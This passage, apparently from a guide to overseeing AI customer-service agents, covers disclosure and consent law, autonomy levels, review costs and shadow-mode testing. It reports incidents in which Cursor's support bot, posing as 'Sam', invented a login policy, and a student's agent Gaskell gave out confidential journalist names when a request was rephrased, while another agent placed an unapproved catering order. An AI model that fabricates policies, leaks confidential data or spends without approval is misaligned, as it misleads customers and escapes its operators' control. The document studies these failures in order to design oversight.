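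Whether a message needs the notice depends on the agent's level of autonomy. The rule does not apply if staff have "properly reviewed" an AI draft and sent it themselves, so requiring approval before sending can make the notice unnecessary. A holding period in which staff may stop a message does not, because the mere possibility that a person could step in does not remove the duty.

The guidelines do not define a proper review of a customer message. Under a separate rule for published articles, the Commission requires a deliberate examination of the substance and says a spell-check is not enough. That standard doesn't formally apply to customer messages, but a retailer whose staff approve each draft within seconds would be unwise to leave out the notice.

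The duty can also apply to messages the company starts, because the Commission includes exchanges that the AI begins. A message about a delay is covered if customers can reply and the agent handles their replies, but probably not if it comes from an address that accepts no replies, because there is no two-way exchange. One clear notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed in riskier contexts, including complaints handling.

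### Consent for marketing messages

Consent rules depend on a message's purpose, so they apply equally whether an agent or a person wrote it. They mainly affect proactive messages. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company sends marketing emails or texts to individuals. An exception allows a company that obtained a customer's address during a sale to advertise its own similar products, provided that it offered a way to refuse at the time and offers one in every message. The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations contain nearly the same rule.

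In the United States, companies can send marketing emails without prior consent. Under the CAN-SPAM Act, they must identify themselves truthfully, include a postal address and stop within ten business days if the recipient opts out. Marketing texts carry more risk because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires prior written consent for those sent with certain automatic dialling equipment, and recipients can claim $500 per message. The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of that equipment in 2021, so many systems that text a customer list may fall outside this rule, though separate limits protect people on the national do-not-call list. If the retailer broke the consent rule by texting an offer to 40,000 people and only 1% of them claimed, it would owe $200,000.

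| Rule | Replies | Delay notices and other service messages | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice that the sender is an AI | Yes, if the agent sends them | Yes, if the agent sends them and handles the answers | Yes, if the agent sends them and handles the answers |
| EU and UK marketing consent | No, unless the reply adds an unrequested promotion | No, unless the message adds a promotion | Yes, with an exception for existing customers |
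| US marketing email | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt | No prior consent, but an opt-out |
| US marketing texts | No, unless the reply is marketing | No, unless the message is marketing | Written consent if the equipment rule applies; do-not-call limits |

An agent can turn a service message into marketing by accident. If it ends a delay notice with a discount on new shoes, the UK's data protection regulator regards the message as marketing, even though its main purpose was to report the delay. Under US email law, whether the message counts as marketing depends on its primary purpose. Recommending shoes is different when the customer has asked for advice.

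A reviewer who reads only the text cannot tell whether the recipient has agreed to marketing. The retailer should have its sending software check every recipient against its consent records, and should instruct the agent not to add offers to service messages.

### Wrong messages that became public

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool from the start-up Anysphere, found that they were logged out whenever they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who contacted support received an email from "Sam", an AI agent, saying that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, but according to eWeek the email described its limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature".

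CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports that a user with the handle "BrokenToasterOven" made the support bot's answer public. It spread on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, and other users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that the answer was wrong, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* adds that the company fixed the bug, announced refunds and began labelling AI replies.

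The false explanation did more damage than admitting ignorance would have, because customers can wait for a company to fix a bug but have a reason to leave if a restriction is deliberate. Giving the bot a human name, Sam, made the damage worse. Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot, and wrote that people hate being tricked by a machine posing as a person.

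Nobody has published how many customers cancelled. Cursor had reached $100 million in annual revenue by then, and its parent was reportedly raising money at a valuation of nearly $10 billion. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, put the valuation at $29 billion that December, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June that SpaceX was going ahead with a $60 billion acquisition. Cursor might have grown faster without the incident, but any lasting loss was too small to notice beside that growth. A retailer whose customers can buy the same goods elsewhere may suffer a more noticeable loss.

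One customer told Goldman that she had stopped using Cursor because support had sent her the same canned reply several times without solving her problem. She thought an AI had probably written it. This would not have made the news on its own, and a company could easily miss that it was why she left.

The other case involves a student project. In March 2026, a reporter at Semafor received an email from Gaskell, an AI agent promoting a technology networking event. Three people oversaw the team of seven agents organising the event. Gaskell offered the reporter an "exclusive", which means that no other journalist gets the story. The reporter asked whether others had received the same offer, and they had.

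Gaskell then refused to name the other journalists, saying its media list was confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it supplied the journalists' names and some of its emails with them. It also disclosed that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. The student behind the project said the agents did not know the difference between public and private conversations. The known consequence is an unflattering article. Semafor mentions no correction to the other journalists, and it is unclear whether anyone had to pay for the catering.

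A person who read Gaskell's pitches one at a time might have approved every one, because each was a normal offer by itself and the mistake was visible only to someone who knew about the others. A retailer would face the same problem if its agent promised the last coat in stock to five customers. To catch this, either the reviewer or the software has to see what the agent has already sent. The leaked names are a different failure. The agent withheld them when the reporter asked directly, then released them when the same reporter rephrased the request. An instruction to keep something confidential is therefore poor protection if the agent can still read the data.

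Air Canada turned a small private mistake into a public one by refusing a refund of about C$650. The refusal led to a ruling that the Washington Post covered and that trade publications were still writing about in 2026. Paying when Moffatt first sent the screenshot would almost certainly have been cheaper.

These cases do not show how likely a wrong message is to become public. Software developers were discussing Cursor's email among themselves, and Gaskell happened to write to a reporter, so both messages reached people unusually likely to notice and publish a mistake. Most wrong messages presumably go no further than the customer.

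### How customers judge one failure

Experiments suggest that people draw broader conclusions from a failure by an AI than from a failure by a person. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, everyone read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read a version that blamed an algorithm, and half read one that blamed a person. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

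The researchers repeated the comparison with other groups and other public benefits:

| Participants | Average rating for another algorithm | Average rating for another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers who knew the usual error rate | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

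The effect size d is the gap between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. At a d of 0.35, a random participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 60% of the time, and at 0.55 about 65% of the time. With no effect, it would be 50%. The effect is consistent but modest, and people who worked in technology showed it as much as everyone else.

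Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In the study of 502 people, participants saw algorithms as much more similar to each other than people are (d = 0.96), and this belief statistically accounted for the harsher inference. In a further experiment, the effect disappeared when participants read that the systems had little in common.

The retailer can't reassure its customers that way, because one agent writes all its automatic replies. A customer who gets a wrong answer from one employee can reasonably hope a colleague will do better, but has less reason to expect that from the same software. If the error came from an outdated help article, the customer is right to expect the same error again.

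Participants in the studies also judged another state's algorithm rather than the organisation that had made the mistake, which is slightly different from what a company needs to know. Applied to companies, the result means that a customer who has read about Cursor may trust the retailer's agent less, even if that agent has never made an error. Most participants also read about someone else's misfortune with a government and answered straight away. A customer given the wrong delivery date has a personal but much smaller grievance, and can choose another shop.

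Longoni and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which seeing a mistake reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human adviser. They also cite Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), who found that people responded less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible. These findings are compatible, because a customer may forgive the company for an agent's mistake and still refuse to deal with the agent again. The company then keeps the customer but loses some of the savings from automation.

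The kind of task matters too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people expected AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do. When an AI failed at something easy for a human, they concluded too readily that it was bad in general. This suggests that a wrong delivery date may harm customers' trust in the retailer more than its $50 price implies, because any employee could have read the date off the tracking page. A clumsy answer to a complicated complaint may do less harm, even though the complaint is worth more money. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and the field experiment it mentions was about parenting advice.

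Evidence on long-term damage to a brand is very weak. The experiments recorded what people said shortly after reading about a failure and did not measure what they bought a year later. The Cursor case covers one fast-growing company and has no comparison group, and the Air Canada decision does not describe how other passengers behaved. The estimates that the retailer loses 5% of customers after a wrong delivery reply and 40% after a wrong answer to a complaint are still guesses.

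The retailer could partly replace the first guess with its own data. It would compare customers who were given a wrong delivery date with customers whose parcels were equally late but who were given the right one, and count how many in each group ordered again within a year. At 45 wrong replies a month, it would have 540 customers in the first group after a year, if it could identify them all. If a fifth of customers normally don't return, chance could move that share by about 3.4 percentage points either way in a group of this size, so the retailer could probably detect a loss of 5% but not one of 2%. For complaints, with 20 wrong replies a month, it could detect only a much larger loss, though one of 40% would be easy to see.

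## Choosing a level of autonomy for each kind of message

On its current estimates, the invented retailer should have staff read every reply to a complaint but would lose money by having them read every delivery update. It therefore needs several levels of autonomy and a way to match them to messages. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, distinguishes scales of how well an agent performs a task, scales of the agent's role towards its user and scales of the user's role towards the agent. The last kind is now also used in risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses a five-level scale of user roles to help classify companies' in-house agents by risk.

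### Five roles for the user

That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper illustrates the levels with one agent that keeps the same model, tools and computer throughout and is asked each time to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

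| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user does the research | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work with the user | The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which literature to explore further | The user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
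| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks for logins and for confirmation of the report's format | The user approves consequential actions and can specify them in advance |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from a large company, likewise rates capability and allowed autonomy on separate five-level scales. The capability rating informs the allowed level of autonomy but doesn't determine it.

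The retailer's calculations support this separation, because a more capable agent weakens the case for review only by making fewer errors. The company has to estimate the loss from an error separately.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy fits their argument less well. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The less involvement the agent needs, the higher its level. A better model would therefore receive a higher level even if its developer had not changed how much it consults the user. The test measures how much autonomy an agent could handle, but the company still has to decide how much to allow.

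### Where the customer fits

Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request. When a customer writes to the retailer, the user is arguably the customer. In that case, an agent that asked the customer questions before answering would count as consulting its user, even if nobody at the retailer saw the conversation. If the user is the employee who supervises the agent, the levels describe the retailer's control but leave out the person a wrong message would harm. Customers who receive a delay notice made no request, so they are not users under either interpretation.

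Whether people bear the consequences of a mistake affects how carefully they check. In Feng and colleagues' example, the user who approves the report's format also has to use the report. But when a support employee approves a message with the wrong delivery date, the customer is the one who waits at home for the parcel.

The retailer's main options also fall close together near the top of the scale. Staff who approve every message are approvers, the second-highest level, although the retailer would consider this arrangement cautious. Once they stop approving messages, the nearest level is observer, where the user can intervene only by switching the agent off. The scale has no separate level for holding a message for ten minutes before delivery, or for having staff read a sample of the messages in a category.

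### A ladder for messages

For messages, it is more useful to define each step by who can stop a message and until when.

| Step | Who can stop a message | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nobody needs to, because the agent's drafts never go out | Not applicable |
| Approval before sending | The reviewer, who must act before the message can go out | No time limit |
| Sending after a holding period | Any person or automatic check that acts in time | The end of the period |
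| Sending within listed categories, with sample checks | Nobody can stop a single message, but staff who find errors in the sample can stop the category | Only later messages |
| Sending everything except listed exceptions | Nobody, unless the message matches an exception | Before sending for exceptions, otherwise only later messages |

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a risk framework with examples from trading and lending, has a similar scale. At its lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, actions go ahead after a timeout unless someone intervenes, which is a precedent for the holding period. At the third, people review logs daily, at the fourth they look only at exceptions, and at the fifth they review no individual actions.

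A retailer that moves from approval to a holding period may never find out that messages are going unreviewed. If the reviewers are away for an afternoon under approval, the queue grows and customers wait, so the retailer will notice the same day. With a holding period, every message still goes out, unread, when its period ends.

The two highest steps differ in how they treat messages nobody foresaw. Suppose the retailer starts selling gift cards. An agent that may send only within listed categories leaves questions about gift cards to staff until someone adds them to the list, whereas an agent that may send everything except listed exceptions answers them from the first day unless someone has excluded them. A company should therefore use a list of exceptions only where a wrong answer to an unexpected question would do little harm, which is rarely the case when the agent has access to customers'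 orders and bills.

### What a holding period adds

People may prefer stepping in when needed to approving everything an agent does. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. Programmers can intervene late because they can usually restore their code. To oversee messages in the same way, a company has to delay delivery.

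*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng and colleagues' levels, treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. Approving a message therefore doesn't make it easier to take back. A holding period does, for a few minutes, because it changes the action so that the agent puts the message in a queue, where staff can delete it.

The delay does little good unless someone reviews messages before they are sent. Suppose the retailer holds its 9,000 monthly delivery replies for ten minutes and staff read a random tenth of them. At $1 per review, this costs $900. If staff catch 70% of the errors they see, they stop about 3 of the month's 45 errors and save roughly $160. Now suppose an automatic check selects the 450 replies most likely to be wrong, and these contain half the errors. Staff then stop about 16 errors at a cost of $450 and save nearly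 $790. Only the second approach saves more than it costs, because staff read fewer replies and find more errors.

### Five properties and a rule

An autonomy scale describes the options but does not tell a company which one to choose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains why autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk. Judged only by the actions they can take, an agent that works alone but can only read data is safer than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The paper grades notifying a customer as "hard to reverse".

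Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a rule for matching autonomy to the action. The rule is meant for software security, where AI systems write code, defend it and search it for flaws, and the paper does not test it on customer messages. It uses five properties:

- **Consequence** is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Ghanem considers this the most important property because it turns an error into a cost.
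- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the agent can check the result. A fixed comparison with a database counts for more than another language model, which may share the agent's blind spots.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether someone hostile can influence the information the agent acts on.

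The rule then sets the highest level allowed.

| Highest level allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy, where people learn of actions afterwards or not at all | Fast, automatic reversal, low consequence, high verifiability and low exposure |
| Bounded autonomy, where the software acts within limits set in advance and people can veto actions and audit a sample | Reversible or verifiable, and too urgent for human review; or meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
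| Approval of each action | High consequence or low reversibility, with enough time for an informed review |
| Advice only, where a person decides and acts | Low verifiability, combined with high consequence or high exposure |

People always make certain decisions themselves, including changing the limits, replacing a model and switching off a control.

The rule can be hard to apply to messages because one message can fit two rows. A delivery reply by email has low consequence, high verifiability and low exposure, but the retailer can't take it back. It fails only that condition for full autonomy, so it qualifies for bounded autonomy. It also fits the row for approval, because it is hard to reverse and leaves time for review. Ghanem does not state which row takes priority. One of the paper's examples suggests using the stricter row, since it allows software to disconnect a live server without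 approval only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it.

The same reply qualifies more easily for bounded autonomy in live chat, because it is verifiable and too urgent for review. But the urgency doesn't make it safer to send. Acting without approval makes sense during a cyberattack, when waiting helps the attacker. In customer service, the urgency often comes from the company's choice of channel, and the retailer could instead pass the chat to an employee or promise an answer by email.

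The retailer can resolve these overlaps by starting each category at approval before sending, and giving it more autonomy only if a typical mistake does little harm and most serious ones can be easily caught or corrected. Delivery status qualifies for more autonomy because software can compare the promised date with the tracking record. Ghanem also argues, without measuring the effect, that reviewers who approve large volumes become complacent, so sampling well-bounded actions can catch more errors than approving every one.

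Complaints should be handled at the approval level at most, because mistakes can have serious consequences and no record shows whether an apology or an offer of compensation is right. This combination of high consequence and low verifiability also meets the conditions for advice only. For approval, Ghanem requires reviewers to form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. The retailer could do this by showing staff the case before the draft.

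### The retailer's messages on the ladder

The table applies the five properties to the retailer's message categories and to its notice to 40,000 customers. For messages, reversibility means how much of the harm a correction would repair. Each step in the table is the highest level of autonomy the retailer should consider for that kind of message, and the agent still has to qualify for it in testing.

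| Message | Consequence | Reversibility | Time-criticality | Verifiability | Adversarial exposure | Highest step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery status | Low | High until the delivery day | Low by email, high in chat | High | Low | Listed categories, with sample checks | Software can check the date against the tracking record, and reading every reply costs more than it saves. |
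| Returns | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Holding period | Software can check the returns window during the hold and pass disputes about an item's condition to staff. |
| Product advice | Low, except on safety | High if returns are free | Medium | Low | Low | Holding period | Bad advice usually ends in a return, but staff must read some held replies because software cannot tell whether the advice is good. |
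| Billing | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Approval | An agent can quote the right balance and still promise a refund nobody owes, and fraudsters have money to gain. |
| Complaints | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Approval | Only someone who has read the case can judge whether the apology or offer is appropriate. |
| Notice to 40,000 | High | Low | Low | High | Low | Approval by two people | Two reviews cost about $40 in total, and no customer is waiting for an answer. |

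Product advice is the hardest kind of message to assign a level of autonomy. A shoe retailer can accept an occasional bad recommendation, but a retailer of child car seats should keep human approval for all product advice. Even the shoe retailer should send questions about safety or allergies to a person.

Some categories also combine messages that need different levels of autonomy. Billing, for example, includes requests for a copy of an invoice. Once software has confirmed who is asking, it can check an invoice copy as easily as a delivery date. If the retailer put these requests in a separate category, the agent could send the copies while staff kept approving refunds. The retailer may also need to divide delivery status by channel, since it can hold a doubtful email but not a doubtful chat reply.

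The retailer can reduce the consequence of a wrong notice by sending it in stages. One of Ghanem's examples is a software patch that goes to a small group of machines first. If the retailer first sent the notice to 400 customers and waited an hour for replies, a mistake found in that hour would have reached 1% of the list.

### Sorting by process or by action

Koch and Wellbrock propose that smaller companies sort whole processes into four groups. They recommend using AI only to assist where data is uncertain or the work requires human judgement, and piloting an agent where the work is frequent and measurable and a person can approve the results. They recommend automating stable, standard cases with limited risk, and avoiding automation where legal, financial or safety risks are high. On these criteria, messages about delivery status are a candidate for automation, those about returns for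 a pilot, and complaints for assistance. However, their examples of work to automate are routing tickets, classifying documents and simple validation, none of which involves sending anything to a customer.

They also offer a score for choosing where to start. A company rates each process from 1 to 5 on nine measures, such as frequency, data availability and business value, and adds up the ratings, with risk reversed so that low risk scores high. A total of 38 or more out of 45 indicates a strong candidate for a pilot. But a process with the worst risk rating can still score 41 if it gets full marks on everything else. The company would do better to rule out risky processes first and use the score to rank the rest.

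Another approach is to require approval only for certain types of action. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files for its user. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The software asks the user to approve "always" actions, such as uploading a file, and carries out "never" actions, such as scrolling, without asking. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed. The model's instructions list sending an email as an action that requires approval, and tell it to request approval when unsure.

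In a study of the prototype with 12 participants, six considered approval unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Four supported approval for payments, and one of those four also wanted it for sending emails. Four participants asked for a third option besides accepting or rejecting an action, which suggests that people reviewing messages also need to be able to edit drafts.

This approach separates risky actions from harmless ones, but it does not distinguish between emails. Singapore's IMDA similarly recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with regular audits of that oversight. If the retailer treated every message as irreversible, staff would have to approve delivery updates as well as refund promises. Approval rules based on action type are useful for messages only if the software treats these as different actions.

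### One level for the agent, the category or the message

The simplest arrangement is a single autonomy level for the whole agent, which staff can remember and an outsider can check. Feng and colleagues propose single-level certificates, in which an independent body states the maximum level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed.

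With a single autonomy level, the retailer has to treat complaints, its riskiest messages, the same as delivery updates, its least risky. Either staff read all 20,000 replies a month at a cost of $20,000, or the agent answers complaints unsupervised.

With the levels in the table, staff would read all 4,000 billing and complaint replies. If they also read a tenth of the 7,000 replies about returns and products, and ten delivery replies a day, they would do about 5,000 reviews a month, at a cost of $5,000. This saves money, but reading every delivery reply would have stopped about 31 wrong dates a month, while the daily sample can only find wrong dates, not stop them. Staff would also miss more errors in returns and product advice.

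Setting levels by category also depends on sorting messages correctly. Suppose the software mistakes 2% of the 1,000 monthly complaints for delivery questions. The agent then answers 20 complaints without review, probably badly, because it treats each as a request for a date. If five of the answers are wrong and each costs $400, the loss is $2,000, close to the $2,250 from all 45 ordinary delivery errors. Some messages belong to two categories, such as one that asks where a parcel is and complains about the driver. These messages should get the stricter level, as should any the software can't classify.

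The most flexible option is to decide message by message, using a confidence score that estimates how likely a draft is to be right. Deciding by category is less precise because categories contain both easy and difficult cases. For example, a delivery question about a parcel with a fresh tracking record is easier than one about a parcel that two carriers have scanned in different cities. There is some evidence that agents can tell such cases apart. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and programming differs from customer service.

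A confidence score does not measure how much harm a mistake would do. An agent may give a delivery date and a promise of compensation the same 98% score, but a wrong promise would do far more harm. The score can also be high when the agent is wrong. An agent that relies on an outdated help article can quote the wrong returns window with high confidence, and Cursor's support agent described an invented policy without any sign of uncertainty.

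The retailer should therefore let the category set the highest level of autonomy and use the score only to lower it. A delivery reply with a low score then goes to a person, as does every complaint, whatever its score. Koch and Wellbrock outline a similar arrangement for an agent that handles customer requests. During its first stage in use, the agent cannot send anything to a customer without approval. It must also pass on every complaint, legal threat, price exception and request for personal data, and any other case where its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They do not suggest a threshold, and a company can choose one sensibly only after comparing the agent's scores with its actual errors.

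## Running the agent in shadow mode

The retailer needs to see what the agent writes about real cases before it can check the error rates it assumed or choose a confidence threshold. In shadow mode, the agent drafts these replies without sending them. Comparing the drafts with staff's replies is only useful if the agent and the employee answered the same message with the same information, and most of the setup is meant to ensure that they do.

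### Setting up the run

The retailer starts by choosing message categories. Drafts cost little, so it can include all five, even complaints, which the agent should never answer without approval. Complaint drafts show what customers would receive if the software misclassified a complaint as a delivery question. Some categories can stay in shadow mode after others go live. Plain, which sells customer-support software, lets companies choose live or test mode each time they assign its agent to a case, so the agent can answer one queue while only drafting replies for another.

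The retailer then freezes the agent's model, instructions, tools and search settings. If someone improves the instructions in the second week, the first week's drafts no longer show how the current agent performs. People will want to fix obvious faults at once, so it is better to plan a short run to find and fix them, then a second run to measure the agent without changing it. Help articles should stay current, because staff also work from the current ones, but the retailer should record which version the agent read.

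For a fair comparison, the agent needs the same information staff had when they replied. If it drafts an answer at 9:00 and an employee replies at 11:00, after a new scan of the parcel, the employee's delivery date will be more accurate because of the scan rather than greater skill. In old cases, the record may already show the refund that staff issued, and the agent can copy it. Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* (August 2026) describes a product that avoids the problem with old cases by drafting only for emails that arrive after a company turns on shadow mode.

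To solve the first problem, the retailer can trigger the draft when an employee opens the case. But a live agent would answer at 9:00, using the older scan. For delivery questions, the retailer should therefore produce one draft when the message arrives, to show what customers would actually receive, and another when an employee opens the case, for a fair comparison with staff.

Next, the retailer blocks every tool that changes anything, so that the agent and the employee don't both issue the same refund. Some tools that seem read-only also have side effects, such as an identity check that texts the customer a code. The support software can have side effects too. Freshdesk creates an event whenever it adds a draft, and a company's automation rules can respond to that event, so the retailer should check that none of its rules contacts customers.

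Blocking tools also makes some drafts unrealistic. For example, an agent like Nubank's, which must wait for the refund tool to report success, can't write the confirmation if the tool is missing. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes using a language model as a stand-in for such tools. The model checks the agent's request against the real tool's format and an invented set of records, then returns a realistic result or an error without performing any real action. Testers can also add errors deliberately. The retailer should do so, because if its payment system rejects 3% of refunds and the stand-in always reports success, testers won't see how the agent handles rejections.

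For each case, the retailer stores the draft and the sent reply as a pair, along with the time, category, agent version, confidence score and tool call results. It also needs to store cases in which the agent wrote nothing, because otherwise an agent that hands over every hard case would get the same score as one that solves them. Plain's test mode records whether the agent would have replied, handed the case to staff or not responded, and companies can retrieve these records with their own software.

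Finally, the retailer fixes the length of the run and the pass mark before anyone reads the results. Freshdesk suggests a defined period, such as two weeks, and going live once the company is satisfied with the quality. That sets the length but leaves the pass mark to people who may have spent months building the agent and want it to pass. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, faced the same temptation when working alone on a program that checks an AI system's output for plausible falsehoods. Before looking at the program's shadow results, Wu wrote down three conditions for switching it on: no unfixed fault that kept causing false alarms, either one confirmed detection or a period without alarms, and almost no running cost on quiet days.

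The second condition was lenient, because it allowed Wu to switch on a checker that had never caught anything. Wu justified this partly on the grounds that the checker was easy to switch off again. A retailer can withdraw an agent's permission just as quickly but can't take back the messages the agent has already sent, so it should require positive evidence that the agent writes good messages before letting it send them.

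In two weeks, the retailer would collect about 4,200 pairs for delivery status but only about 470 for complaints. How many pairs it needs depends on how rare the errors are. The period covered also matters, because two weeks in October won't include the returns that follow Christmas. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support system that first records staff's work, typically for a week or at least one business cycle.

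If the agent fails, the retailer fixes it and runs it again on new cases rather than the ones that prompted the fix.

### Hidden and visible drafts

Both products put the draft where staff can see it. Freshdesk's product puts it in a private note on the case, and the employee can insert it into the reply with one click, edit it, ignore it or rate it. Messages the agent would have sent automatically, such as the one announcing a handover to staff, also become private notes. Plain's product adds a private entry to the case history and doesn't otherwise change the case. Neither sends anything to customers by itself. To keep drafts hidden, the retailer would have to store them somewhere staff don't look while answering customers.

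An employee who has read the agent's draft no longer writes an independent reply. Suppose 30 of the agent's drafts in 1,000 returns cases are wrong. If the drafts are hidden, employees will normally have written something different in those 30 cases, so comparing each draft with the employee's reply reveals the errors. If employees can see the drafts, they may paste half of the wrong ones without noticing. Those 15 replies match the drafts, so the retailer finds only the other 15 errors and estimates an error rate of 1.5% instead of the true 3%.

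Visible drafts also distort the human baseline. If staff would have made 10 mistakes in those cases on their own, they may now have made up to 25, so the run underrates staff as well as overrating the agent. Customers may also have received up to 15 wrong messages that nobody would have sent without the run, so visible drafts lack the main safety advantage of shadow mode.

Visible drafts produce feedback that a hidden run can't, because an employee who has just read the case can tell the retailer why a draft is unusable. Staff also save time whenever they can use a draft. Borovkov and colleagues' system gives an idea of how much feedback this produces. Staff had to accept or correct each message the model suggested, which is a form of approval before sending. They accepted 50.81% of the suggested chat messages, compared with 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a chat and 86.73% of suggestions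 to click a control.

Adding 40,000 of the corrections to 170,000 ordinary training examples raised the model's accuracy from 14.88% to 25.72% on a test set of cases that staff had rejected, and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary cases. But a rejection doesn't always mean the suggestion was wrong. The researchers studied 9,370 rejected suggestions of all kinds and attributed 37.2% of the rejections to employees' preferences or optional steps. A retailer would therefore underestimate the agent's accuracy if it counted every unused draft as an error. It would also miss some errors if it counted every pasted draft as correct.

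It makes sense to measure with hidden drafts first and show them to staff afterwards. The retailer can also do both at once by hiding the drafts in a random half of cases. It can then compare the hidden drafts with the replies staff wrote without seeing them, and compare staff replies between the two halves to see how the drafts affect their work. If employees send a wrong date in 1% of replies when they can't see a draft and in 1.5% when they can, the drafts are making their replies less accurate. The retailer would want to know that before relying on the same employees to approve the agent's messages.

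### Why a shadow run tests one message at a time

Even with hidden drafts, the customer sees and answers only the employee's messages. For example, a customer writes that a jacket is too small and asks what to do. The agent drafts a reply offering a refund and a return label, but the employee asks which size the customer needs, and the customer says a large. The agent then reads the real conversation, including the employee's question, and its next draft correctly offers to exchange the jacket for a large. The customer accepts and asks when it will arrive, and the agent's third draft gives the right date.

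The retailer can now compare three of the agent's drafts with the replies staff sent, and two of the drafts are as good as the replies. But if the agent had been answering the customer, nobody would have asked about sizes. The customer might have insisted on an exchange, or taken the refund and bought a jacket elsewhere. The agent's second and third drafts were good because an employee had already asked about sizes.

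The comparison can also be unfair to the agent. If its first draft had asked for an order number, but the employee had found the order by email address, the customer would never have supplied the number. The draft would look like a pointless question, even though the conversation it would have started might have ended well. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about replaying recorded sessions with a new agent in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. Once the agent acts differently, the recording no longer shows how the user should respond.

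This problem is well known in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. The program learns from situations the expert reached, but its first mistake can take it into one the expert was never in, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Borovkov and colleagues cite work by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) on how such errors compound.

A short calculation shows how much a shadow run could miss. Let ε be the chance that the agent makes an error in any one message, and T the number of messages it sends in a conversation. In shadow mode, staff put the conversation right after each message, so the run predicts T × ε errors. In the worst case, every message after the first error is also wrong. The expected number of errors is then roughly

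ε × T(T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of the length. At an error rate of 2%, a conversation of three messages has 0.06 expected errors according to the shadow run and 0.12 in the worst case. With ten messages, the numbers are 0.2 and about 1. Real conversations should fall somewhere in between, because customers often correct an agent that has misunderstood them.

The limit therefore matters little for questions that one reply settles, which probably include most emails asking where a parcel is. It matters more for returns disputes and for live chat, where people tend to send several short messages. The retailer can count from its records how many conversations in each category end after the first reply.

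Imitation learning also offers a remedy: let the program act and have the expert correct it in the situations it reaches. Approval before sending works similarly, because the customer answers text that the agent wrote and an employee then corrects the next draft. Borovkov and colleagues compare their process to this method. Approval doesn't remove the limit entirely, since the customer is still answering the employee whenever a draft has been rewritten.

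### Simulated customers

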